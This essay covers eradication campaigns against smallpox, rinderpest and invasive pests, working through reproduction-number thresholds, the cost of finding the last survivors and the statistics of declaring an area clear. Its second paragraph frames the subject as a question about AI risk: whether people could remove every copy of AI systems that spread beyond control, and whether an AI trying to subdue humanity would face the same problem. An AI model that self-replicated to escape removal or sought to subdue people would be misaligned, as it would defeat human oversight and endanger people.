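# Eradication campaigns against pathogens and invasive species as tests of eliminating distributed populations

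## What eradication means and the arithmetic behind it

Eradication campaigns are organised attempts to reduce a population permanently to zero, such as a virus worldwide or the rats on one island. Governments and health agencies have mounted them for about a century, with a few complete successes and many expensive failures. The campaigns test what it takes to eliminate a distributed population, meaning one whose many separate members can each survive and reproduce without a centre. Capturing an army's headquarters or a power grid's control rooms can disable the rest, but a distributed population has no equivalent target. Eradicating it requires reaching every member and then keeping the population from coming back.

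People who study the risks of artificial intelligence ask this question about both AI systems and humanity. If AI systems copied themselves from computer to computer outside anyone's control, could people remove every copy? Humanity is also a population without a centre, so an AI that set out to subdue it would face the same problem as an eradication campaign.

### Control, elimination and eradication

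Control means holding a population down to a tolerable level through continuous effort. Dowdle gives diarrhoeal diseases as the example in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. Elimination means reaching zero in one region while the disease persists elsewhere. Britain has eliminated malaria, but travellers still bring in cases every year, as Whitty (2017) notes in *The Eradication of Infectious Diseases*. Eradication of a disease means permanent zero worldwide, after which vaccination can stop. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, although the systematic review *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* found goals of these kinds for 27 infectious conditions. Smallpox is not extinct in Dowdle's sense, because the United States and Russia keep stocks of the virus.

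Pest managers apply the word "eradication" to smaller areas than epidemiologists do. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a feasibility study whose criteria date from 1995, Bomford and O'Brien (2020) count a pest as eradicated when a campaign with a fixed end date has permanently removed every wild population from a chosen area. An epidemiologist would use "elimination" for clearing a single island. The pest managers' usage makes sense where the sea keeps the target from returning, as worldwide coverage does for a disease. Bomford and O'Brien treat a campaign without an end date as continuing control.

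### The critical fraction

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes when nobody is immune and nobody tries to stop it. The effective reproduction number, Re, is the same average under actual conditions. Cases increase when Re is above 1, and the disease eventually dies out if Re stays below 1. If Re is 2, one case leads to two and then four, while if it is 0.5, eight cases lead to four and then two.

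How many people must a campaign immunise to get below that line? Fine, Eames and Heymann, in *Herd Immunity*, draw the case of an infection with an R0 of 4. Each sick person has four contacts close enough to infect. If three of the four are immune, one new infection results and the number of cases stays level; if more are immune, it falls. In general, when a share p of the population is immune, only the remaining 1 − p can catch the infection, so

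Re = (1 − p) × R0.

The average number of new infections per case, R0(1 − p), is below 1 when the immune share of the population, p, is greater than the critical fraction, 1 − 1/R0. If a vaccine blocks transmission in only a share E of those who receive it, the campaign has to vaccinate a larger share of the population, (1 − 1/R0)/E.

| R0 | Critical fraction | People the campaign can miss | Coverage needed if the vaccine works in 95% |
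|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 1 in 5 | 84% |
| 15 | 93% | 1 in 15 | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 100 | more than 100%: impossible |

An R0 of 15 is roughly that of measles. The bottom row is also realistic, since Whitty puts malaria's R0 above 100 in many areas, particularly in Africa. At that level, a tool that is 95% effective cannot end transmission even if everyone receives it, so a campaign has to combine several tools.

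The derivation holds only if people mix at random and vaccinators reach them at random, and neither is true of any actual country. Sometimes nonrandom mixing lowers the coverage needed. Fine and colleagues imagine a population in which each high-risk case infects five other high-risk people, while each low-risk case infects one low-risk person. R0 is 5 and the formula gives 80%, but vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone would prevent outbreaks. More often, nonrandom mixing makes outbreaks harder to prevent, because people who refuse or miss vaccination tend to live near and meet one another. A country can therefore exceed its critical fraction on average and still contain towns where Re is well above 1. The smallpox vaccinators found that they were often vaccinating the same people repeatedly and missing others every time. Whitty notes that as a disease grows rare, it contracts into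 scattered areas of high transmission, and a campaign has to find and clear each one. For these reasons Fine and colleagues advise managers to aim to vaccinate everyone and treat the threshold as a rough guide.

McMaster University's *R0, density thresholds, and eradication* explains that immunisation acts like a fall in a parasite's birth rate because it deprives the parasite of hosts. Trapping and poisoning raise a pest's death rate instead, but the algebra is the same. If a pest multiplies λ-fold in each generation and hunters remove a share p, then (1 − p) × λ animals remain for each one that was there before, and the population shrinks only if p is greater than 1 − 1/λ. Bomford and O'Brien collect one-year growth rates for culled herds of 20% for feral horses, 75% for feral goats and 86% for feral pigs. Taking a year as the generation, λ is 1.20, 1.75 and 1.86, so hunters must remove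 more than about 17%, 43% and 46% of the animals every year before the populations start to shrink.

Smaller animals are harder to eradicate. *On rate of increase (r)*, a study of wild populations in Australia, put the annual removal threshold at 65% for foxes and 97% for house mice. Those thresholds apply to maximum growth, which follows a large reduction. When undisturbed, the same populations hardly grew on average, because food and space were already taken. A manager who judged the task from an undisturbed population would therefore badly underestimate it. Hamnett (2024), in *Stochastic population models to identify optimal and cost-effective harvest strategies*, a study of feral pigs, notes that eradication programmes regularly fail to remove enough animals.

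### How long the decline takes

A population declines when Re is below 1, and the lower Re is, the shorter the campaign has to be. After n generations, a population of one million has shrunk to 1,000,000 × Re^n. It reaches a single member when n = ln(1,000,000) / −ln(Re), which is about 20 generations at an Re of 0.5 and about 131 at 0.9. For an infection that passes from one person to the next every two weeks, that is about nine months and five years, respectively.

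Both campaigns would make steady progress, but the slow one is far more vulnerable to interruption. If a war or vaccine shortage interrupts the work and Re rises to 2 for one generation, the fast campaign loses one generation's progress, while the slow one loses between six and seven generations' worth.

The same exponential arithmetic explains why the New Zealand ecologist John Parkes, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, said that where eradication is the aim, "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure." If an operation kills 99% of a million goats, the remaining 10,000, growing at 75% a year, will number a million again in a little over eight years.

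### Three conditions for removing a pest

Bomford and O'Brien give three technical conditions for eradicating a pest, and a campaign that misses any one of them fails. The campaign must be able to reach every member of the population that can breed. It must remove members faster than the population replaces them, at every density down to the last individual. No new members may come in from outside. In *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, Byrom and Parkes give the same three as the critical rules. Published checklists of eradicability add economic and political conditions.

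A campaign can reach every member of a population without catching every member at each attempt. A trap that takes a third of the animals each month is enough, provided that every animal runs some risk of entering it. If some animals inherit a fear of traps or a resistance to the poison, the campaign removes the others and leaves a population on which its methods don't work. The usual remedy is to combine methods. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, managers used traps, poison and trained dogs against possums, so an animal wary of one was still exposed to another.

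The equivalent obstacle for diseases is a reservoir, which is a place, host or dormant state in which the target persists out of the campaign's reach. Ebola virus persists in bats and yellow fever virus in monkeys, so immunising every human being would not eradicate either virus. Weeds can similarly persist as seeds in the soil. Dowdle does not regard a reservoir as an absolute barrier, because a campaign can sometimes treat the reservoir too, but planners may not know that it exists. The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people swallow in drinking water, was down to its last few human cases when its staff found that dogs could also carry the worm.

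Campaigns that meet the other two conditions can still fail because they cannot keep newcomers out. In Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales, managers believed they had removed every resident fox from 20,400 hectares at an initial cost of $18,000. But young foxes kept wandering in from the surrounding farmland, and baiting the reserve's margins against them cost about $16,000 a year. An eradication that needs such yearly baiting is hard to distinguish from continuing control. California counted 27 successful programmes against insects, but 15 of them were against the same species, the oriental fruit fly.

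Mobility can matter more than fertility in eradication. The ecologist M. B. Usher, cited by Bomford and O'Brien, compared two mammals that invaded British waterways. Trappers eradicated muskrats, which breed fast but spread slowly. The campaign failed against mink, which breed much more slowly but travel much further. A high λ requires more trappers, whereas wide dispersal keeps enlarging the area they have to cover.

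### The last few

If an island has 1,000 goats and a hunter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any particular goat on a given day, the hunter can expect to find about one goat a day at first. With ten goats left, the hunter finds one every hundred days on average, and the last goat takes an average of 1,000 days. Ignoring births, removing all the goats takes about 7,500 hunter-days on average, and the final ten goats account for 39% of that time. Going from ten goats to five takes nearly as much hunting as going from 1,000 to 500.

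In actual campaigns, too, the last animals are the most expensive to remove. On Raoul Island, a New Zealand territory of less than 30 square kilometres, finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days, and removing each of the last five cost $10,000. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) reports that hunters removed 79,579 goats from Santiago Island for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 took a year and a half and cost $2 million of that total, or $2,000 each, compared with about $52 for each of the others.

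High cost per animal does not by itself stop a decline. In the imaginary example, the hunter removes the same share of the herd each month whether it numbers 1,000 or ten, so a hunter who kept working at the same pace would eventually remove the last goat. In real campaigns the removal rate falls, partly because the people paying for the hunting see few goats shot and little damage done, and lose interest. This happened with yaws, a bacterial infection related to syphilis. After early success there were so few cases that attention moved elsewhere, the control programmes collapsed, and in many parts of the world the disease returned almost to its former level.

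The survivors are also harder to hunt than the original herd. The campaign on Raoul lasted 12 years, and each annual cull left goats that had learned to avoid hunters and dogs. As the vegetation grew back, it gave them cover and more food, and their birth rate doubled. The hunters then had to remove twice the share of the herd each year to keep it in decline, when the goats were hardest to find. This is the main argument for eradicating a population quickly.

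Some small populations die out without being pursued, because their members cannot find mates. This is an example of the Allee effect, in which individuals do worse as their numbers fall. The best evidence comes from the gypsy moth, a European insect that strips the leaves from North American forests. *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* (Tobin, Robinet and colleagues, 2009) reviews the records of 192 potential colonies that traps detected in Washington State between 1974 and 1996. Of these, 162 died out without treatment, 123 of them within a year. Colonies where the traps had caught more than seven males almost always became established.

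Field experiments suggest that the mechanism is a failure to find mates. When researchers tethered virgin females to trees for a day, males found nearly all of them where moths were plentiful but few where moths were sparse. Males also emerge earlier than females, and in a small colony many leave before any females emerge. Foresters exploit this weakness by dropping plastic flakes soaked in synthetic female scent. The scent prevents males from locating females, and the method has eradicated sparse populations without killing any moths.

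A campaign against such a species can stop before killing every individual. Liebhold and Bascompte (2003), in *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, fitted a model to gypsy moth data and found that killing somewhat more than 80% was easily enough to eradicate isolated colonies that were already small. This is consistent with Parkes, because 1% of Santiago's goats would have been nearly 800 animals, with no shortage of mates, while 20% of a colony of ten moths is two.

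Relying on small populations to die out on their own would be rash. Among the smallest gypsy moth colonies, about four in five failed in Washington State, but only one in five failed in Wisconsin, which is close to the main infestation. Viruses don't need mates to reproduce, and Bomford and O'Brien warn that nobody knows the minimum viable numbers for most pests and that a single fertile pair is sometimes enough.

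### When the searchers find nothing

Eventually the traps stay empty and the clinics report no cases, which can mean either that eradication has succeeded or that a few survivors remain undetected. Byrom and Parkes describe deciding between the two as partly a statistical problem, because managers have to put a probability on their belief that nothing is left.

Suppose one search of the whole area has probability s of finding survivors if there are any. Then n independent searches all miss them with probability (1 − s)^n. With s = 0.3 and ten searches, that is 0.7^10, or 2.8%.

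This is the chance of finding nothing given that survivors exist. The manager wants the reverse, the chance that survivors exist given that the searchers found nothing, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Write π for the probability of survivors before the searching began, and assume that no search reports an animal that is not there. Then

P(survivors | nothing found) = π(1 − s)^n / [π(1 − s)^n + (1 − π)].

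With a prior of 50%, the ten empty searches reduce the probability of survivors to about 2.7%, and three more empty searches would bring it below 1%. The result depends heavily on the prior. If the poisoning had left large gaps and the manager had put the chance of survivors at 90%, the same ten searches would reduce it to 20%. After a thorough operation with a prior of 10%, they would reduce it to 0.3%.

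The calculation assumes that searches are independent, which is its weak point. A rat that avoids one kind of trap will probably avoid it the next night too, so ten searches with that trap may be little more informative than one. Searchers who change their methods, or look where earlier teams did not, come closer to the calculated 2.8%.

Uncertainty also adds up over a large territory. If a campaign divides a country into ten zones and declares each clear at 95% confidence, the chance that all ten declarations are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, assuming the errors are independent. That leaves about a 40% chance that survivors remain in at least one zone.

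Searching everywhere until the figures are good enough is expensive, and finding one survivor reveals little about where the others are. According to Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication*, managers who drop poison from the air normally wait for any survivors to breed until they become obvious, then repeat the operation. Waiting makes detection easier because it lets the pest population grow. Ten overlooked goats, increasing at 75% a year, would become more than fifty after three years.

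## Smallpox: finding and containing every outbreak

A pest manager can sometimes let overlooked animals breed until they become obvious. Health workers could not let missed smallpox cases spread in the same way, because the severe form, variola major, killed up to a third of the people who caught it. They also had less need to wait, because almost everyone with smallpox had an unmistakable rash that made cases easier to find.

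Smallpox spread more slowly than measles or polio. *Estimating the medical capacity required to administer mass prophylaxis*, a study of a hypothetical outbreak in Korea, gives 3.5 to 7 new infections per case among people with no immunity, which implies a critical fraction of 71% to 86%. About two weeks passed between a case and the cases it caused. Patients infected others only once they had the rash, usually through face-to-face contact, whereas polio mostly spreads from people without symptoms. Survivors did not become long-term carriers, and no animal harboured the virus.

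The vaccine was also unusually good. One dose gave lasting protection, and the freeze-dried form still worked in about 95% of first vaccinations after six to nine months without reliable refrigeration. The vaccine even protected people who had recently caught the virus. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Permanently End Diseases*, Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who worked on the campaign in India, puts the limit at six days after infection. Vaccinators who reached a patient's family quickly could therefore prevent the next round of cases.

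### Why mass vaccination fell short

Until 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) relied entirely on mass vaccination. It originally aimed to vaccinate 80% of a country's people within four or five years. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's official history of the campaign, calls that figure arbitrary. In 1964 an expert committee raised the target to 100%, because smallpox persisted in parts of India where recorded vaccinations had passed 80% of the population. But much of the vaccine was too weak to work, and the recorded vaccinations included many repeat doses.

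Better vaccine did not fully solve the problem. When the WHO began its intensified programme in 1967, more than three-quarters of the people in India, Indonesia and Pakistan were already fully or partly immune, yet all three countries still had smallpox. This is possible because if 75% of people are immune and R0 is between 3.5 and 7, Re is between about 0.9 and 1.75, and the disease dies out only at the low end of that range.

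Crowding and travel made smallpox harder to eliminate in South Asia. Investigators traced the source of 6,227 Indian outbreaks in 1974 and 1975, and 18% had come from outside the state. In Ethiopia, only 2% had come from outside the province. According to the official history, which leaders of the campaign helped write, mass vaccination alone eliminated smallpox, or would have done, in South America and most African countries, but it probably would not have been enough in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia or Pakistan.

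### How surveillance and containment worked

The alternative was to find each outbreak and stop the virus from spreading beyond it. Parts of this approach were old. According to Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024) in *Etymologia*, its forerunners include the English town of Leicester, which adopted prompt notification, isolation and quarantine in 1877.

The approach depends on every case coming from an earlier case. With two weeks between cases, an unbroken chain of infection produces at least 25 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases a year has no more than about 20 chains, which a few teams can find and break. Many programme directors found this reasoning hard to accept and kept recording cases as "sporadic", as if they had no source.

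The first step was to have every clinic report its number of smallpox cases each week, even if it was zero, because clinics that sent nothing were often near large undetected epidemics. India had 8,167 reporting units. Routine reports still missed most cases, and in Brazil investigators who followed up a reported case found 50 others on average. Search workers therefore took a picture of a smallpox patient to schools, markets and eventually individual houses, and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. By 1974 most Indian states also paid a reward for reporting a case.

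When a team confirmed a case, it isolated the patient, preferably at home, because hospitals spread the disease so often that campaign staff called them "smallpox transmission hospitals". *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* describes how, late in the campaign, the team hired four guards for each infected house and nailed shut all but one of its doors. The guards vaccinated visitors and fetched the patient's food, water and firewood. If a supervisor found the house unguarded, all four lost their jobs and their pay.

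The team then numbered the houses in the village and listed every resident by name before vaccinating anyone, which made it harder for families to hide people. Vaccinators worked through the list in one to three days and slept in the village to reach people who spent the day in the fields. By 1975 Indian teams were vaccinating everyone within a mile of an outbreak, which meant 4,000 to 5,000 people in the countryside and about 80,000 in a city. Other workers searched every house within ten miles.

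A vaccinator stayed in the village for 28 days after the last patient fell ill, and later in the campaign for 42 days. Forty-two days is long enough for three more generations of cases, so the team would probably notice any chain of transmission it had missed. An investigator also asked where the first patient had caught the disease, and often found another outbreak that nobody had reported. A typical operation in India in 1975 cost about $2,700.

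### Eastern Nigeria, 1966–67

In December 1966 William Foege, an American epidemiologist, was waiting for vehicles and supplies in Nigeria's Eastern Region when a missionary told his team about smallpox in a village. The team borrowed transport, vaccinated people in the village and along the nearby roads, and stopped the outbreak within four weeks, at 19 cases. Missionaries with a radio network helped find two more outbreaks, of 14 and five cases, and the team contained both within three weeks.

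Foege and his colleagues then set up weekly reporting by radio and sent vaccinators wherever cases appeared. By the end of June 1967 transmission seemed to have stopped, although the programme had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people, or about 6%. In a later account of the campaign, Lane lists this work first among four observations that led the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC) to put more emphasis on containment.

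Eastern Nigeria was an imperfect test of the method. Staff reached some of the 750,000 through mass vaccination in and around the towns of Abakaliki and Enugu. The area of the first outbreaks had also recorded no epidemic since 1950, and the virus had arrived from further north, so it might have died out there without help. But few people away from the roads had been vaccinated since 1950, so widespread immunity could not explain the team's quick success.

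Historians disagree about how much credit the African work deserves. *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) objects to CDC-sponsored histories that credit a few American visionaries with developing the method in Africa and spreading it around the world. Even the official history records several other origins. Researchers in Pakistan reached similar conclusions between 1965 and 1968, A. R. Rao stopped transmission in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1968, and staff in Indonesia pioneered school inquiries, village-by-village searches and rewards.

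### India, 1973–75

By September 1973 only Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan still had continuous transmission. India reported 88,114 cases that year, its highest total since 1958, and its government and the WHO decided to search whole states village by village.

The first searches found far more cases than routine reports had recorded. According to *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the official history, the state of Uttar Pradesh had reported 354 cases in the week before its October search, and searchers found 5,989. Bihar had reported 134, and searchers found 3,826. The searchers had asked about the previous two months, which explains some of the difference, but they had also missed many villages. Supervisors claimed that the first search had covered 90% of villages, but separate teams checked and found that it had covered less than half.

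After each search, independent assessors visited between 5% and 20% of places. They came to favour the villages most likely to have been missed, such as remote or very poor ones. If searchers had visited less than 85% of an area's villages, they had to search the whole area again. This minimum later rose to 90%.

Finding outbreaks helped little while teams could not contain them. In Bihar, new outbreaks found per search rose from 405 in December 1973 to 2,374 in March 1974. Containment teams vaccinated only the nearest 20 or 30 houses and had too few staff to reach most outbreaks. Airline and railway workers went on strike, and drought and then floods drove refugees across the state. Migrant workers returning from Jamshedpur, a steel-making city in southern Bihar, helped start about 300 outbreaks in 11 Indian states and Nepal. India reported 188,003 cases in 1974, and The Caravan, an Indian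 magazine, puts the year's deaths at 31,000.

Bihar's health minister wanted to return to mass vaccination. At a meeting in June 1974, a physician from one of the districts said that when a house caught fire in his childhood village, people threw water on the burning house and left the others alone. The minister gave the programme one more month.

The programme used the summer, when smallpox spread less, to recruit more epidemiologists and tighten containment. Staff counted an outbreak as pending until at least four weeks had passed since its last case, a minimum later raised to six.

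| End of month | Pending outbreaks in India | Of these, in Bihar |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | 6,401 | 3,874 |
| September 1974 | 2,124 | 1,727 |
| December 1974 | 285 | 205 |
| March 1975 | 40 | 15 |
| June 1975 | 2 | 0 |

The monsoon accounts for part of the early decline, but the total kept falling from January to May 1975, when smallpox normally spread fastest. Containment had improved by then. In 1974, between 25% and 30% of outbreaks produced further cases more than 20 days after containment began, compared with 5% in 1975. Staff aimed to find three-quarters of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case, but managed only 57% in 1974–75. That was evidently fast enough, since they still had a chance to stop transmission when they found an outbreak late.

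In April 1975, 115,000 health workers searched India house by house, and assessors found that they had covered between 85% and 96% of villages, depending on the state. The country's last smallpox patient was Saiban Bibi, a homeless woman from Bangladesh who developed her rash in May while begging at a railway station in Assam. In the days before she reached hospital, the station sold 4,535 tickets to 68 towns and cities. Health workers searched and vaccinated along the routes, and no further cases appeared.

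### Somalia, Birmingham and certification

Bangladesh had its last case in October 1975, which left Ethiopia as the only country known to have smallpox. But in February 1976 D. A. Henderson, who headed the WHO's smallpox unit, wrote that funds for Ethiopia would run out in April or May.

The virus then re-established itself in neighbouring Somalia. Both countries had variola minor, a mild form of the disease that left patients able to walk and work, and many of the people at risk were nomads. Vaccinators travelled with infected groups for weeks. In India, house-to-house searches had uncovered 62% of outbreaks and public reports only 8%, but in Somalia public reports uncovered 48%, largely because young nomads went looking for cases to earn the reward. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, an unvaccinated hospital employee, in 1977.

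The virus infected people once more the following year, when it escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building, caught smallpox and died.

Before certifying an area, the WHO required at least two years of searching after its last known case. Two years is about 52 generations of infection, long enough that a continuing chain of visible cases would probably be noticed. Between March and November 1976, searchers visited 110 million Indian households, according to the University of Michigan Library's *Zero smallpox*. They also recorded chickenpox and measles, which let supervisors test the quality of the search. If workers in one area reported far fewer rashes than workers elsewhere, special teams searched that area again. From 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case of smallpox, but nobody successfully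 claimed it. An independent commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO's member states accepted its finding in May 1980.

### Containment or prior immunity?

Ring vaccination means vaccinating the people around each case. Popular accounts often credit it with ending smallpox, though one objection is that decades of mass vaccination had already brought Re, the average number of people each case infects, close to 1.

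The Indian record suggests that containment played a large role. Smallpox kept spreading there despite years of high immunity, then collapsed when searching and containment improved. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports the same pattern for Indonesia and Pakistan, where the end of transmission followed better reporting and containment more closely than any rise in immunity.

But prior immunity made containment much easier. Suppose R0 was 5. With 75% of people immune, Re is 1.25, and teams need to prevent just over one in five of the remaining infections to bring it below 1. With nobody immune, they would have to prevent more than four in five. The rings were also sometimes enormous. In Jamshedpur, teams ended up vaccinating house to house across the whole urban area of 800,000 people and most of the surrounding villages. In western and central Africa, staff gave 33 million vaccinations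 in 1969 while concentrating on containment.

Computer models suggest that ring vaccination could work without prior immunity, under favourable conditions. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, simulated outbreaks in a fully susceptible population and found that vaccinating direct contacts could be enough if doctors diagnosed cases rapidly. The size and length of the contained outbreaks varied widely, and the effort required depended on R0. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* compares combinations of ring and mass vaccination in simulated populations of 10,000. With mass vaccination of 2% of the population each day, deaths averaged about 48, and adding capacity for 20 ring vaccinations a day reduced them to about 20. Thorough mass vaccination could also end the simulated outbreaks but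 used more doses.

No large country tested containment on a population without prior immunity, so the historical record cannot fully separate the effects of immunity and containment. Immunity probably brought Re near 1 in South Asia, and containment then pushed it below. The official history takes a similar view. It concedes that the WHO unit's 1972 proposal to stop mass vaccination was "extreme and simplistic", but says the proposal seemed necessary to change national strategies. By 1977 some WHO advisers regarded any mass vaccination as heresy.

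### Coercion in the last stage

A campaign that must reach every outbreak can rarely let people refuse vaccination. According to the official history, refugee camps withheld food from people until they accepted vaccination, and Botswana's government threatened to expel a religious group that resisted. Police sometimes accompanied vaccinators. Around Jamshedpur, officials barricaded the main roads and let only vaccinated people pass.

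Some vaccinators used physical force. In a May 1975 report reprinted in *India and the Himalayan Area*, a supervisor in Bihar described how his team climbed over the walls of a family's compound after the family refused vaccination, and "forcibly inoculated each family member". A four-month-old baby, whom the family had kept off the team's list, later developed smallpox. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* cites the historian Paul Greenough's research on heavy-handed methods in India and Bangladesh, including a police-backed visit to a tribal household in Bihar in 1975. According to the article, coerced vaccination was not common in South Asia or elsewhere.

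Coercion contained some outbreaks, but it hindered surveillance, which depended on people volunteering information. Families hid patients to keep them out of hospital. When Afghanistan banned variolation, an older practice of deliberately infecting people with material from smallpox sores, the public stopped telling health workers who the variolators were. Many Indians already had reason to distrust officials, because the government was also running a coercive family planning campaign, as California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* recounts. Resentment of coercion may also have made later vaccination campaigns harder.

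### What the campaign did not destroy

The campaign ended the spread of smallpox among people, but one official laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold stocks of the virus. Scientists also published its full genetic sequence in the 1990s, so even if both stocks were destroyed, someone could in principle use biotechnology to recreate the virus. Smallpox could now return through an accident, as in Birmingham, or a deliberate release, rather than through an overlooked patient in a remote village.

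The consequences of a release also grow with time. Countries stopped vaccinating after eradication, so most people alive today have no immunity. A new outbreak would start with Re close to the R0 of 3.5 to 7, several times higher than the Re that Indian teams faced in 1974. *Summary and Assessment*, Lederberg's review of what should follow the eradication of a virus, recommends keeping enough vaccine for an emergency and continuing surveillance after routine immunisation ends. It also notes that smallpox surveillance had lapsed and would need to be restarted.

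## Rinderpest: clearing a cattle virus from remote herds

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, was a viral disease of cattle, buffalo and other hoofed animals. Rinderpest and smallpox are the only two viruses that the WHO counts as eradicated, according to Tufts Now's *15 Years After the Eradication of Rinderpest, Lessons Still Ring True* (2026). Some strains of rinderpest caused hardly any visible illness in cattle, whereas almost every smallpox patient had a rash that searchers could look for. The virus lasted longest among nomadic herds in war zones with few roads, refrigerators or government vets.

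The severe form of rinderpest caused fever, mouth sores and diarrhoea, and could kill more than 90% of a herd with no immunity. According to Anipedia's *Infectious Diseases of Livestock*, a veterinary textbook, an epidemic that swept Africa between 1887 and 1897 killed 5.25 million cattle south of the Zambezi River. Officials in South Africa held the virus at the Orange River for a few months with quarantine and a 1,600-kilometre fence. The virus reputedly crossed with a cattle drover wearing trousers he had found in a sack of meat.

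Several traits nevertheless made rinderpest easier to eradicate. Njeumi, Taylor and colleagues note in *The long journey* (2012) that the virus spread only through close contact and survived poorly outside an animal. Cattle that recovered were immune, and a vaccine made from any one strain protected against all of them. European governments eliminated the disease without a vaccine, by slaughtering infected and exposed cattle and restricting trade. Slaughter was culturally unacceptable in India, and African governments did not impose it on nomadic herders, so campaigns there depended on vaccination. By the 1960s they had a cheap, safe vaccine that gave lifelong immunity. Walter Plowright and R. D. Ferris had made it by growing the virus in calf kidney cells until it no longer caused disease.

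### Joint Project 15 and the return of the virus

The first attempt to rid Africa of rinderpest, Joint Project 15, ran from 1962 to 1976 in 22 countries. Vaccinators moved from region to region, aiming to make more than 90% of cattle immune by vaccinating animals of every age once a year for three years. By 1976, Kenya had issued commemorative stamps, and the virus seemed to survive in only two zones, one around the Mali-Mauritania border and the other in Ethiopia and Sudan.

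Vets had always struggled to reach herds or control their movements in those two zones. The *EMPRES Transboundary Animal Diseases Bulletin* (2011), a history of the campaigns published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) after eradication, attributes the failure partly to poor surveillance. Officials did not clear the last three or four pockets of infection, or even formally recognise them. The project also had no plan for what should follow the vaccination rounds.

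When the project and its funding ended, many governments cut back vaccination or stopped it altogether, because they were short of money and had seen no rinderpest for a decade. An animal's immunity lasts for life, but a herd loses immunity as calves replace older cattle. If 90% of a herd is immune and unvaccinated calves replace a fifth of the animals each year, the immune share falls to 72% after one year and 46% after three. Mariner, McDermott and colleagues, in *A model of lineage-1 and lineage-2 rinderpest virus transmission in pastoral areas*, later estimated an R0 of 4.4 for the virulent strain in southern Sudan, which implies that about 77% of a herd must be immune to prevent an epidemic. The herd in this example would fall below that threshold within a year.

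Rinderpest began to spread again in the late 1970s. One strain moved west from Sudan, another moved east from Mali and Mauritania, and the two met in Nigeria. Trucks carried infected cattle along the trade routes, and the virus soon regained most of the territory it had lost, much as malaria had returned where control lapsed. Njeumi and colleagues put the deaths at hundreds of thousands of domestic and wild animals, while FAO has elsewhere written of millions. Emergency vaccination, with more than $20 million of international funding, brought the epidemic under control by the mid-1980s.

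The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which sets international standards for controlling animal diseases, attributes the resurgence to the interruption of vaccination. That explanation is partly right, since the virus could not have spread so far through immune herds. But India's experience suggests that continued vaccination would not have eradicated the virus. Indian vets vaccinated almost 1.5 billion cattle between 1954 and 1990. Outbreaks fell from 8,156 in 1956–57 to about 300 by the mid-1960s, but there were still 140 to 160 a year at the end of the 1980s. Coverage was uneven and traders moved cattle between states, so the campaign was not a reliable test of thorough vaccination. It does show that a very large campaign could go on for decades without eliminating the last pockets of infection.

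### A vaccine that herders could carry

The second African attempt, the Pan African Rinderpest Campaign, began in 1986. It also started with mass vaccination, but the existing vaccine spoiled quickly in the heat, and vets could not keep it cold on long journeys to remote herds. In the 1980s the American vet Jeffrey Mariner developed a version called Thermovax, which used a different cell culture and a freeze-drying process that left less moisture. It lasted 30 days at 30°C if it was not mixed with liquid until it was needed.

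Vaccinators could now travel on foot for weeks, and they no longer had to be vets. Aid organisations trained herders as community animal health workers, who vaccinated cattle in their own areas and reported signs of disease. In the parts of southern Sudan where the Swiss branch of Vétérinaires Sans Frontières worked, 206 were active by the end of 2002, supervised by five vets and 30 assistants with more training. Southern Sudan had been at war for about 20 years, but its last confirmed outbreak was in 1998. According to *Rinderpest Eradication* (Mariner, House and colleagues, 2012), conventional methods had failed in the wider region because of weak government, insecurity and poor infrastructure.

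Herders also helped vets find the virus, because they watched their animals every day and often remembered outbreaks that no official had recorded. In an approach called participatory epidemiology, investigators asked herders what signs of disease they had seen, when they had last seen them and where the cattle had been, then examined animals and took samples. Mariner and colleagues checked herders' memories against a model built from both laboratory data and herders' accounts. The model predicted 1.2 years between epidemics in southern Sudan, where herders reported gaps of one to two years, and 4.2 years in Somali herds, where herders reported gaps of about five years.

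### From blanket vaccination to the remaining pockets

The same study estimated R0 separately for the virulent strain in southern Sudan and the mild strain in Somali herds. The critical fractions below are 1 − 1/R0. The last column shows Re when 60% of a herd is immune.

| Strain | R0 | Critical fraction | Re with 60% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virulent, southern Sudan | 4.4 | 77% | 1.8 |
| Mild, Somali herds | 1.2 to 1.9 | 17% to 47% | 0.5 to 0.8 |

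In a paper on Sudan from about 2001, FAO reported that routine vaccination campaigns could rarely make more than 70% of cattle immune in remote nomadic herds, and usually managed 60% or far less. That was too little to stop the virulent strain, but it reduced the number of sick animals, which made the virus harder to find. Partial immunity may also have helped the virus persist. A virulent strain can infect nearly every animal in a small herd with no immunity and then die out, but it spreads more slowly in a partly immune population and can last until new calves are born.

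In Ethiopia, annual vaccination campaigns reached up to a third of all cattle, but rinderpest continued into the 1990s. Epidemiologists found that the virus persisted in a few remote herding areas and that epidemics elsewhere started from them. From 1993 vets stopped routine vaccination in the areas that only received infection and concentrated on the herds where the virus persisted. An epidemic in the highlands tested this decision in 1994. It took more than six months to stop and crossed into Eritrea, but it spread slowly and did little damage. Within two years Ethiopia had eliminated the disease.

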